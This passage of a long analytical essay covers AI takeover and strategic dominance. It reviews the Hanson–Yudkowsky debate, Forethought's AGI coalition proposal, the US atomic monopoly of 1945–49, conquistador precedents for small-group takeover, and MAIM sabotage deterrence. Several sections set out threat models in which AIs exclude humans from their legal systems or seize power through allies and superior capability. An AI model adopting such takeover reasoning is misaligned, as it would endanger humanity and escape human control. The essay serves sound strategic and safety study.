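
Hanson also argued that in a world with many AIs, the AIs would need laws and property rights to keep peace among themselves, and it would be hard for them to exterminate people without damaging those institutions. People would own only a tiny fraction of the wealth, but that would be plenty to live on. He thought economists understood well how selfish creatures could cooperate. AIs might have to spend somewhat more on policing than people do, but not vastly more.

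Yudkowsky thought that humans rely largely on a sense of honor to prevent betrayal, because they cannot watch everyone who might betray them. In his view, AIs that could inspect each other's source code would not need honor and could easily agree to exclude humans from their legal system. Hanson's answer depends on AIs being unable to draw a clear line between humans and themselves, so that each AI fears losing its rights next and has a reason to protect everyone's. If AIs can see that humans are slow and defenseless in a way that no AI is, they can take humans' property without fearing for their own. People have often kept strong property rights for themselves while taking other people's land, so a system of law does not automatically protect outsiders.

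### For and against a single authority

Hanson's strong dislike of winner-take-all scenarios puzzled Yudkowsky, who found a future without a singleton far more frightening. One reason was that if many powerful agents could attack each other at any time, they would devote a large part of their resources to weapons and deterrence.

Another reason came from Hanson's work on space settlement. If nobody owns the resources in space, colonists have to race for them. Those who use up more of each place they reach to send out the next ships can get ahead of those who stop to live there. Over time, most colonists would be the kind that does little except spread. Hanson had called this "burning the cosmic commons", though describing it did not mean he approved.

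Yudkowsky's last reason was that a world with no common authority could not forbid atrocities. Someone with a large enough computer could create huge numbers of conscious minds and torture them where no one could rescue them. Countries can make slavery rare today without a world government, but rare might not be good enough if one offender could have more victims than all the people who have ever lived.

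Yudkowsky said that a good future needs either a singleton or stable, worldwide rules that would prevent these outcomes. He thought uploads could establish such rules without a sudden leap in AI, by setting up a constitution that let a majority of the population control the most basic functions of all their computers.

Bostrom argues more generally that a good singleton could solve coordination problems that may be unsolvable while many independent agencies share power at the highest level. He developed the idea in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People have not yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If ordinary people could have made nuclear weapons from common materials, independent governments might not have been able to prevent a catastrophe. Bostrom thought that protecting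 against such inventions would require extremely effective policing and strong global governance, and that both could also be very dangerous.

Hanson said it was not obvious that people should refuse a singleton if they could choose what kind it was, but he was wary of the war that might be needed to create it. That objection applies mainly to a singleton that one side imposes. It is weaker against a federation that countries join voluntarily, although any country that refused to join would raise the same problem.

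Shulman, who was more willing to consider global control, pointed to another danger. He would not be surprised if the top ten thousand members of North Korea's ruling party, given the choice, kept the future's resources for themselves instead of sharing them with everyone. He added that a group could take power with noble intentions and gradually come to do the same.

The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, estimated this risk in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008). He guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. Unlike an arms race, which can end in many ways, a government that can defeat every threat to itself may never end. Caplan's figure is only one economist's guess, but it helps show why a singleton is hard to recommend even to people who accept everything Yudkowsky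 said about the alternative.

### What Hanson would do if Yudkowsky were right

Yudkowsky asked Hanson for a "line of retreat", a plan for what to do if an unwelcome belief turned out to be true. He thought people judge evidence more fairly when they have such a plan. Hanson answered that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight and try to make sure that he won or, failing that, that the people who most shared his values did.

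This disappointed Yudkowsky. He had asked about large jumps in the ability of one AI, and Hanson had gone straight to the worst consequence. Yudkowsky expected someone who came to believe in such jumps to ask how to avoid a total war. Hanson might then support, for example, regulations that slowed AI while people found ways to improve human intelligence.

Hanson then said that he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition. In "Stuck In Throat", a post he wrote the same day, he agreed that if nobody could prevent others from building an AI able to take over the world, the only reasonable strategy was to try to be first with one whose goals were known and carefully chosen. But he doubted Yudkowsky's premises, above all that an AI could improve so fast that other teams would have no time to react.

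He gave a more vivid version of this answer two weeks later. In it, a dozen people stand around a ring that will make whoever grabs it all-powerful. He said he would grab it himself if he thought the group could not agree, someone else was about to take it, and he would use it better than that person. He accepted that others might see this as an act of war and kill him before he reached it. If he got the ring, he would make no sudden moves and would take advice.

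But Hanson still thought it dangerous to announce a plan to build an AI that would take over the world. He wrote that this "sure sounds like total war", however kind you say the AI will be. He compared it to threatening to squash an ant while badly underestimating what the ant can do in return. If AIs can't take over easily, a project that announces such a plan could cause a serious and needless conflict.

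Yudkowsky thought his plan, called "coherent extrapolated volition", answered the fear of what the winner would want. The AI would work out what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more and had thought longer, and would act on that instead of on its programmers' political ideals. Two projects that plan to impose different ideals, such as libertarianism and social democracy, each have a reason to stop the other, but if both adopt Yudkowsky's plan, it matters much less which one finishes first. He compared the plan to dividing a pie equally instead of taking all of it.

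Hanson replied that this was still Yudkowsky's choice of what the AI should care about. It might be a better choice than most, but many people would not be grateful to live under it and would try to stop it. The plan could reduce conflict among projects that accepted it, but it could do little to reassure a government that did not trust the programmers to carry it out, or did not want humanity's combined wishes to override its own.

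### What was only a quarrel about words

Part of the dispute was over the meaning of "winner take all." Yudkowsky meant only that the winner would have the option to dominate, while Hanson took the phrase to mean that everyone else would lose everything. Hanson said that in that case it makes little difference whether the winner shoots you or lets you starve.

Yudkowsky replied that he was not waging a total war in Hanson's sense. He cooperated with the rest of the world whenever he went to the supermarket, had nothing against dissent or luxury, and did not think all his dealings with other people were zero-sum. But Hanson had also said that a total war exists as soon as any substantial group believes in it, and a government that heard of Yudkowsky's plan might reasonably conclude that it was under attack. Both men could be right, because Yudkowsky was describing his own attitude and Hanson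 was describing how people would react to him.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were also worried about different conflicts. Hanson eventually asked whether Yudkowsky's main concern was how the winners of a race would treat the losers or whether an AI would turn against its makers. Yudkowsky immediately answered that it was the AI. Hanson's warning and his proposed remedy, that rivals buy shares in each other, were mostly about people fighting each other. He took the idea for the remedy from the board game Imperial, in which the players are bankers who lend money to the great powers around the First World War. A player whose country faces an attack can fight back or buy control of the attacker.

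Suppose two laboratories are competing for a prize of 100, and each owns 40% of the other. The winner's owners get 60 and the loser's get 40, so neither side has much reason to risk a war. But this works only if the winner has to honor the shares. Shulman had similarly argued that a firm could promise its lenders any interest rate, because no court could make it pay after it went through an intelligence explosion. Cross-ownership can therefore reduce conflict in a race for profit, but it offers little protection in the case Yudkowsky feared.

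Hanson and Yudkowsky also had real disagreements about whether AIs would respect human property and how much it matters if future beings have different values. Yudkowsky thought the future would be nearly worthless if almost no one in it cared about what people care about now. Hanson expected values to keep changing as they always had, and found this easier to accept. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky has a stronger reason to want a singleton, because it could stop values from drifting.

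Their most important disagreement was about speed. Hanson calculated that Yudkowsky's AI would have to become more than a hundred billion billion times more capable within about a week. Yudkowsky said that this figure was too high, except perhaps for the last stage, once the AI had nanotechnology. He said that an AI might need years to reach the critical point, and that his main argument would still hold if the rapid growth after that point took two years.

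Hanson argued that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but not unheard of. If takeoff lasts that long, though, the builders face the political problem Hanson had raised. Working openly invites attack, and rivals who discover a secret project have good reason to suspect the worst.

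### How several countries might share control

A more recent proposal is for countries to agree on who controls the AI before anyone builds it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if the first project to build AGI became a world government without anyone planning it.

Its argument begins with a decision developers have to make about whom an AGI should obey when its written principles are unclear or someone wants to change them. The obvious choice is the project's governing board. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the board might be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing a similar system. The board could then choose whether to give power back, for example by publishing the model.

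How likely this is depends on how fast the AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how little the project needs from outsiders. It also depends on who runs the project. A company's government could take over the project. A single country might face threats of war, or lose access to the parts it needs to make chips, unless it shared the model. A coalition of countries would be harder to stop, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer powerful countries outside.

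Forethought nevertheless favors a coalition of democratic governments, because its members could resist if one of them became authoritarian. A coalition makes it less likely that one person will rule the world, but more likely that the project will be able to rule it.

The proposal leaves most countries out, partly because the United States would probably refuse to give up so much power. It also includes the argument that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million, while going from there to all eight billion multiplies it by only 80. But by the same measure, a ruling class of ten thousand would be halfway from one to a hundred million, and few people would consider it half as good as a democracy.

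The coalition would weight its members' votes and then fix them. If each country had one vote, a country of 3.4 million people would have about a hundred times as many votes per person as the United States. If each person had one vote, a country could seize control by creating digital citizens as fast as it could build computers for them. Fixed votes prevent this, but they could become very unfair if populations changed greatly.

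The arrangement would also be temporary, because people might design a better one with more time to think and AGI to help them. The model is Intelsat, the international satellite organization, which began in 1964 under interim rules that gave the United States a majority of the votes. Permanent rules replaced them in 1973 and ended that majority. But the United States had a reason to keep its Intelsat partners satisfied, because a satellite link between countries needs a ground station at each end. A country that controlled a superintelligence might not need its partners.

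Countries outside the coalition are most likely to react as Hanson feared. If they expect the project to become a world government, they may steal the model, neglect safety to catch up, or attack. Forethought therefore recommends giving them large benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. The benefits could begin before the project has an overwhelming advantage. The assurances are harder to make credible, because outsiders would have no vote and no way to enforce them later. They would have to rely on the coalition's members to hold each other to the promise, even when every member would gain by breaking it.

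## Whether a monopoly on a weapon brings domination: the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949

A few days after "Total Tech Wars", Hanson wrote that people should test a new theory on familiar cases before applying it to remote ones. For winner-take-all technologies, the closest familiar case is the atomic bomb. Yudkowsky wrote in *Total Nano Domination* that the bomb gave the United States a supreme military advantage "for that brief instant at the end of WW2". A reader asked whether Panama could have conquered the world if it had been the only nuclear power in 1945. Another reader replied that nobody would have dared to attack Panama, but it had too few people and ways of delivering bombs to take over the world.

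The United States had far more people and airplanes than Panama, but it faced a milder version of the same problems.

### From two bombs to two hundred

The United States exploded its first atomic device in New Mexico on July 16, 1945, and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August. The Soviet Union exploded its first on August 29, 1949, so the American monopoly lasted a little over four years.

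The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official totals. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher ones.

| Year | Official total | Gartner's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The two counts probably differ because they refer to different times of year. The official figure for 1947 matches the number of bombs at the end of June. If the higher figures are for the end of December, the two series combine into a steady rise from 1947 on: 13, 32, 50, 110, 170, 235. The United States therefore had no more than about thirty bombs for more than half of its monopoly.

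In the spring of 1947 the American stockpile probably held parts for about seven bombs, none of them assembled. Putting one together took 39 men more than two days. According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), planners thought they needed about four hundred bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, and the armed forces had no teams to assemble the few they had. When Truman learned this in 1947, someone in the room thought he "looked grim and gray".

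Very few people knew how weak the arsenal was. *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (Federation of American Scientists, 2010) describes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law on atomic energy, complained that only a handful of officials knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The secrecy may have made the monopoly look more powerful than it was. But the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union, had told Moscow how much uranium and plutonium the Americans were producing, so Soviet analysts could estimate the size of the arsenal.

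Delivering the bombs was at least as hard as making them. Each weighed about five tons, and only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry one. Strategic Air Command, the force responsible for atomic attacks, had just 22 of these planes in 1947, according to Jacob Battle's paper on its early years. A B-29 could fly a little over 4,000 miles, and Moscow is about 4,700 miles from New York, so the bombers would have had to start from bases in places such as Britain. General Curtis LeMay took over the command in October 1948 and soon ordered a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio, in which no crew completed the mission as planned.

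### What an attack on seventy cities would have achieved

By 1949 the United States had enough bombs to carry out a large attack. Its war plan, Trojan, began with about a month of strikes on targets in seventy Soviet cities, using 133 atomic bombs. A committee with two officers each from the army, navy and air force estimated their effects in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949). The committee expected the strikes to cause up to 2.7 million deaths and another 4 million casualties, reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, and quickly leave the Soviet Union short of aircraft fuel.

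The committee did not expect the Soviet government to surrender or lose control of its people. It thought that bombing would make most of them more willing to fight, because it would seem to confirm what their government had told them about foreign powers. It also thought the Soviet army could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East, though the army would weaken later as supplies ran out. These conclusions are plausible because the Soviet Union had kept fighting in the Second World War despite losing about 27 million people, ten times the committee's highest estimate of deaths from the bombing.

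The estimate also assumed that every bomb would reach its target, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, were separately studying whether the bombers could get through. If a third of the bombs had failed to arrive and the damage had fallen in proportion, Soviet industry would have lost 20 to 27 percent of its capacity instead of 30 to 40 percent.

Harmon and colleagues still thought the bomb was the only way to do serious damage quickly, and strongly recommended using it early if war came. They saw it as a large advantage, but expected that armies would have to finish the war. *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council policy paper of April 1950, similarly concluded that a heavy first blow might allow the United States to become the stronger side, but only "in a war of long duration".

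### Why the United States did not use its monopoly to dominate

The shortage of bombs is enough to explain why the United States did not conquer the Soviet Union before about 1948, but it is a weaker explanation for the years that followed. By 1953 the United States had 1,169 bombs, while later estimates put the Soviet total at about 120. The American lead in capability was much larger than it had been during the monopoly, yet the United States still did not attack. This is an imperfect test, however, because by then the Soviet Union could have destroyed London or Paris in return.

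Even before it had a bomb, the Soviet Union could retaliate with its conventional forces. The United States had cut its armed forces from about 12 million in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. Western planners credited the Soviet army with 175 divisions, although many existed largely on paper. If the United States had bombed Soviet cities, the Soviet army would probably have taken the countries the United States most wanted to protect, at least for a time. This was a strong reason not to start a war at any point during the monopoly.

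It does not fully explain why the Americans gained so little from merely having the bomb. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded the western sectors of Berlin. The United States sent sixty B-29s to Britain as a warning, but none of them could carry atomic bombs. Stalin ended the blockade eleven months later, after the British and Americans had shown that they could supply the city by air. He seems to have judged, correctly, that the United States would not use atomic bombs over a dispute of that size.

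American planners also had poor intelligence. They chose their targets partly from old maps and captured German photographs, and they did not know how close Soviet scientists were to a bomb. In 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953, and it repeated that estimate on September 20, 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test. A government that expects to keep its monopoly for four more years has little reason to hurry, so poor intelligence helps explain why American leaders felt no deadline. It is a weaker explanation for why they did not seek domination, because better information might have made them either more cautious or more aggressive.

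Truman's reluctance to use the bomb also mattered. The historian Wellerstein (2025) describes a meeting in July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, at which the secretary of defense asked Truman for control of the bombs, then held by the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Truman replied that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it killed women, children and unarmed people, and he turned down the request two days later. Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the army, had complained that it made no sense to spend 98% of the atomic energy budget on weapons that nobody was going to use.

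Truman had not ruled out using atomic bombs, however. That September he tacitly approved a policy under which the military would plan for atomic war and the president alone would decide whether to use the bomb. Wellerstein reports that Truman told military leaders he prayed he would never have to make that decision, but would make it if necessary. He was much more reluctant to start an atomic war than to fight one that the Soviet Union had started.

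A more ruthless president might have threatened the Soviet Union much more openly, but would still have faced the same shortage of bombs before 1948 and the same Soviet army throughout the monopoly. By 1949 the United States could do the Soviet Union terrible harm, but it probably never could have ruled the world. It therefore probably did not have a decisive strategic advantage as Bostrom defines it.

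### Proposals to strike before the Soviet Union had a bomb

Some people wanted to act while the monopoly lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote soon after the war that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would let no country outside its firm alliances make atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's capacity to make them if it tried.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the monopoly to lead to a world government. In the late 1940s he argued that the western countries should form an alliance, invite the Soviet Union to join, and threaten it with war if it refused. He expected the threat to work, but thought that if it failed, a war while only one side had the bomb would be less terrible than a war when both did. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in London that the Soviet Union should hear that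 its cities would be destroyed unless it left Berlin and eastern Germany.

*A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs* lays out the reasoning by retelling the nuclear arms race as a story about an unnamed technology. One country with the technology was bad enough, but two or a dozen would be worse, and every country that fell behind had to get the technology too. On this view, the time to stop the spread was when only one country had the bomb.

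A rough calculation shows why intelligent people found the case for a preventive attack persuasive. Suppose that an attack in 1949 would have killed 3 million people, and that a later war between two nuclear powers would kill 300 million. Judged by deaths alone, the attack would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of the later war by more than one percentage point. This assumes that the attack would have ended the Soviet bomb program without leading to a long war in Europe. The military's own estimates gave little support for either assumption. The Soviet Union would probably have kept most of its industry, and its government would have had a strong reason to build a bomb as fast as possible.

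Calls for a preventive war continued after the monopoly ended. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly said, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" In an August 1950 speech, Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the government immediately disowned the speech. A week later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites in a week if given the order.

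*NSC 68* considered a preventive war and rejected it, partly because a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and partly because it would probably not force the Soviet Union to surrender. Because there were both moral and military objections, it is hard to know whether the United States would have attacked if it had expected a quick and easy victory.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States also offered to give up its monopoly. In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who later chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous part of the atomic industry, from uranium mines to reactors. The group thought inspections alone would fail because a country could run a reactor for peaceful purposes and then quickly divert its plutonium to bombs. Under the proposal, only the authority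 could run such reactors, so anyone who found one under a country's control would know that the country was breaking the rules.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of the proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. He added that countries that broke the rules must face swift punishment, and that members of the Security Council must not be able to veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had once the control system was working.

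The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order. Countries would first agree to ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, then settle the details of control. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan needed Soviet agreement and never took effect.

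Each proposal required the other side to take the greater risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have let foreigners survey its territory and given up its program while the Americans still had bombs. Stalin would have had to trust an authority in which the United States and its friends had a large majority. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no way to check whether Soviet scientists were building some. The Americans did not help their case by exploding two bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, during the talks.

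A better sequence might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and he probably would not have accepted a promise that nobody would have one. The plan was a serious attempt to put a technology that its drafters feared might be winner-take-all under joint control before anybody could win. It failed even though only one country had the bomb and uranium plants were large and hard to hide.

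Shulman (2011) thought countries would have more to gain from arms control for AI than they had from nuclear arms control, partly because a small lead in AI research could produce a huge difference in military power and partly because the research would carry a high risk of catastrophe. But he also expected an agreement on AI to be harder to verify and enforce. If he is right on both points, the failure of the Baruch Plan is weak evidence about whether governments will want an AI treaty, but it is a bad sign for their ability to agree on the order in which to disarm.

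### What spies contributed

Fuchs, who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also passed on information. The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the one that destroyed Nagasaki. In "Stalin and the Bomb" (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years.

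Spying could not save the Soviet Union more time because a design is only a small part of what a country needs to make a bomb. The Soviet Union had to find and mine uranium, purify graphite, build reactors and learn to separate plutonium from highly radioactive fuel. Soviet scientists also had to check the stolen information, since it might have been a trick. Enrico Fermi's first reactor began working in December 1942, two years and seven months before the first American explosion. The first Soviet reactor began working in December 1946, two years and eight months before the first Soviet explosion. Soviet scientists knew from the spies which design worked, but making the plutonium for it took them about as long as it had taken the Americans.

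Other kinds of diffusion also helped the Soviet project. In August 1945 the United States published an official account of its own project, which Soviet publishers soon translated. Soviet officers found about a hundred tons of uranium compounds in Germany, which one participant said saved about a year. The bombing of Hiroshima made public the most valuable fact, that an atomic bomb would work. In 1951 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of its own design that was lighter than its copy of the American bomb and nearly twice as powerful, so its scientists had evidently needed the American design more to save time than to understand how to build a bomb.

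A spy who stole an AI model's weights would get the product itself, which is more like stealing bombs than stealing a design for them.

### The shorter lead in hydrogen bombs

The United States pulled ahead again with the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to start nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times as powerful. Its lead lasted between nine months and three years, depending on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The first American device exploded on November 1, 1952, but it weighed about eighty tons and no airplane could carry it. In August 1953 the Soviet Union exploded a much weaker bomb that got part of its power from fusion and was small enough to use as a weapon. It did not explode a true two-stage hydrogen bomb until November 1955. The Soviet Union dropped that bomb from an airplane, and in this respect it was ahead of the United States, which first dropped a hydrogen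 bomb from an airplane six months later.

Spying helped the Soviet Union less with the hydrogen bomb than with the atomic bomb. Fuchs had passed on early American ideas, but that design did not work, and Soviet scientists seem to have found a working design largely on their own.

The American lead in hydrogen bombs was shorter than the lead in atomic bombs, but the gap in capability was much larger. According to the Department of Energy, the total explosive power of the American arsenal was 4 megatons in 1949, 50 in 1952 and 2,880 in 1955. An officer who heard Strategic Air Command's war plan in 1954 had the impression that it would leave the Soviet Union "a smoking, radiating ruin" within two hours. The Soviet Union had few bombers that could reach American cities. If the United States could ever have destroyed its rival and survived, it was probably then, five years after its monopoly on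 atomic bombs had ended. President Eisenhower said that year that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war.

The American lead soon shrank. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) says that the Soviet Union eventually matched every American technical advance, including smaller warheads, longer-range missiles and better accuracy. Norris quotes Chester Barnard, who had worked on the Acheson-Lilienthal proposal and in 1950 called the search for security through technical superiority "a most deadly illusion". Norris's account supports Hanson's view that leads fade, but it also shows that each lead gave the follower a reason to work harder.

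### How a few hundred Spaniards prevailed

Small forces have sometimes conquered far more people than the United States could control with its atomic monopoly. In "Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover" (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a group with a tiny share of the world's resources can take over a large region if it has better technology and strategy, and that the advantage need not be vast.

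Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and by August 1521 he had taken the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in November 1532. Both forces had steel weapons, armor, horses and a few guns. Kokotajlo thought experience mattered too. The Spaniards knew how earlier conquests had gone, while their opponents had never met people like them and had to guess what they wanted.

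Cortés's local allies did most of the fighting in Mexico. The Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlan in June 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. He returned the next year with roughly 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other cities where people hated Aztec rule. Without these allies, he could hardly have surrounded or taken the city.

Disease weakened both empires. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the new emperor. In Peru an epidemic had probably killed the previous Inca ruler, and two of his sons then fought a civil war that ended just as Pizarro arrived. When readers of Kokotajlo's post stressed how much disease had mattered, he added that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption.

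His third example is meant to show that disease was not essential. Afonso de Albuquerque captured Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515, which gave Portugal control of much of the Indian Ocean trade. He had only a few thousand men, and the people he attacked were already used to Eurasian diseases. But he took ports and shipping routes, not the large states inland. The example shows that better ships and guns could give a small force a lot of power without the help of disease, but it doesn't show that they could win an empire of millions.

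All three examples are also successes, and many similar expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into the interior of Florida in 1528, and four of them survived. The conquests show that a small force can sometimes win, but we can't use them to estimate how often.

The Aztecs and Incas were in a much worse position than the Soviet Union in 1949. They could not attack Spain, and they had only a few years to learn to fight horsemen or make steel. The Spaniards could also take over an existing government. Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa, whose subjects continued to obey him in captivity and brought a roomful of gold for his ransom. American bombs could not have given the United States this kind of control over the Soviet government, even if they had killed Stalin.

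This comparison poses a problem for Hanson's argument because it shows that a conqueror does not need to be self-sufficient. Cortés depended on his allies for food, porters and soldiers, and they helped him because each expected to gain. The comparison also gives Yudkowsky's picture of a sudden technological leap less support than one might expect, because the Spaniards' technology was old and they won as much by exploiting quarrels as by using superior weapons. An AI or a company that sought power could win in the same way without a monopoly on anything.

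### Stopping a leader by sabotage

The Soviet Union had no good way to stop the American bomb project, but rivals might be able to stop an AI project. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, if one state tries to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds.

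Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rivals would have a strong reason to sabotage the leader's AI project, because they would be in danger whether the leader controlled its AI or lost control of it. The rivals could start by spying on the project. They could then secretly disrupt training, for example by hacking or with an employee's help, and later launch open cyberattacks on data centers and power supplies. If all this failed, they could bomb the data centers. Hendrycks and his coauthors argue that this threat already exists, since data centers are large, fragile and hard to hide. They want governments to make deterrence more stable by explaining in advance how they would respond, building data centers away from cities and allowing inspections.

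The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Critics at RAND and elsewhere have pointed out that a country in a nuclear standoff has to strike only if its enemy has already attacked, while under MAIM it has to attack, at the right time, a rival that has so far only trained a computer program. The forecaster Peter Wildeford and the researcher Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work, because governments cannot see each other's progress clearly and may not have time to act once they detect it.

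A government's decision to sabotage a rival's project would depend heavily on its estimate of the rival's progress. Suppose the government would lose 100 if the rival came to dominate, and would lose 20 to retaliation if it tried sabotage, which would succeed half the time. Sabotage is then worthwhile if the government thinks the rival is more than 40% likely to succeed. A rival might therefore avoid an attack by hiding its progress, or provoke one by boasting about a project that is going badly. If sabotage would succeed only one time in five, it would not be worthwhile even if the rival were certain to succeed, so the threat of it would not deter anyone.

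Another objection is that sabotage may only delay a project and drive it into hiding. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger and more secret effort to make nuclear weapons. The computer worm Stuxnet, which outside researchers attribute to the United States and Israel, probably destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, but Iran soon replaced them. A few months' delay could matter more in AI if the rival behind the sabotage used it to catch up. But a leader that expects sabotage may spread its computing over many sites or build underground.

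Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, have replied that deterrence does not need perfect information or precisely defined limits. They propose that the main warning sign should be AI that does AI research without people, because rivals could respond to it before anyone had a superintelligence. They expect spies to learn about such a project from its employees, messages and computers, and point out that moving large data centers underground would take years and attract attention. They also argue that the alternatives are worse, since a state that believes its rival is about to dominate it may attack whether or not anyone has planned for such an attack.

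This answers the objection about precise limits better than the one about time. Companies already use AI for a growing share of their research, so a rival would have to judge when humans had stopped making important contributions. Governments could investigate, threaten and bargain if progress then took years, but they might have to decide from a single intelligence report if it took weeks. American intelligence took five days to detect the first Soviet atomic test, which scattered radioactive dust across the Pacific, and its forecasts of the date had been off by several years.

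### When a monopoly would be decisive

A monopoly on a weapon can be decisive only if its holder can produce the weapon quickly. The United States needed three years to get from two bombs to fifty because plutonium was scarce. An AI project with the spare hardware that Yudkowsky expected could go from one copy of its AI to thousands almost immediately. That is one reason to take seriously Shulman's claim that a small lead in AI research could matter more than a four-year lead in atomic bombs. The copies would still have to make weapons, break into military networks or do something else that gave their owner power over other countries.

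To dominate its rivals, the holder of a weapons monopoly would need to do more than destroy cities. It would need to disable their forces before they could retaliate and find their laboratories before they could build the same weapon. The United States could do neither with its bombs in 1949. AI might help with both if it could find hidden submarines and missile launchers or take control of the computers that command them, but it would have to find nearly all of them. If a country had 200 nuclear missiles and an attack destroyed 99% of them, the remaining two could still destroy two cities.

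The holder of the monopoly would also have to govern the people it defeated. Cortés and Pizarro did this through local allies and captured rulers, whereas the United States would have needed an enormous army. A reader of *Total Nano Domination* thought that self-replicating machines would not need occupation troops and could reach their targets on their own. Robots and automated surveillance are much less exotic and could have a similar effect. They would make conquest cheaper by replacing soldiers and police, who have to be paid and sometimes refuse orders.

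A monopoly on the bomb could bring domination only if its holder wanted to dominate. Truman did not, but his reluctance came from him and his government rather than from the bomb. If Stalin alone had had the same 170 bombs in 1949, they might have had a very different effect, because he already had the army needed to occupy Western Europe.

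## Whether leads in AI are growing or shrinking

Leads in AI are harder to track than the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which began and ended on known dates. AI leads last months instead of years, and companies often keep their best models to themselves for a while. A lead can also shrink by one measure while it grows by another.

### Months and points

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first models that reason at length before answering. At this pace, a developer six months behind the leader trails by about 7 points. If progress were twice as fast, the same six-month lag would mean a gap of about 14 points.

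When the leader speeds up, the size of its lead depends largely on how soon the follower speeds up too. For example, a follower might start six months and 7 points behind a leader whose pace then doubles from 14 to 28 points a year. The table shows where the follower could be a year later.

| What the follower does | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 14 points a year | 21 | 9 |
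| Doubles its pace after six months | 14 | 6 |
| Doubles its pace at once | 7 | 3 |

Suppose a follower is six months and 7 points behind when the leader doubles its pace. If the follower doubles its own pace at once, it stays 7 points behind but its lag shrinks to three months. If it takes six months to do so, it falls 14 points behind but its lag is still six months, so measuring only in months would miss the wider gap.

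Points are also an imperfect measure of what a lead is worth. They show how well models do on tests, and nobody knows how many points a country would need to disable another country's missiles.

### How far behind the followers are

Every model to reach the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI, though the lag has ranged from four to fourteen months.

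Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closer to the best closed models. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, May 2026) estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch's estimate in October 2025 was three months, so the gap had grown slightly. It averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

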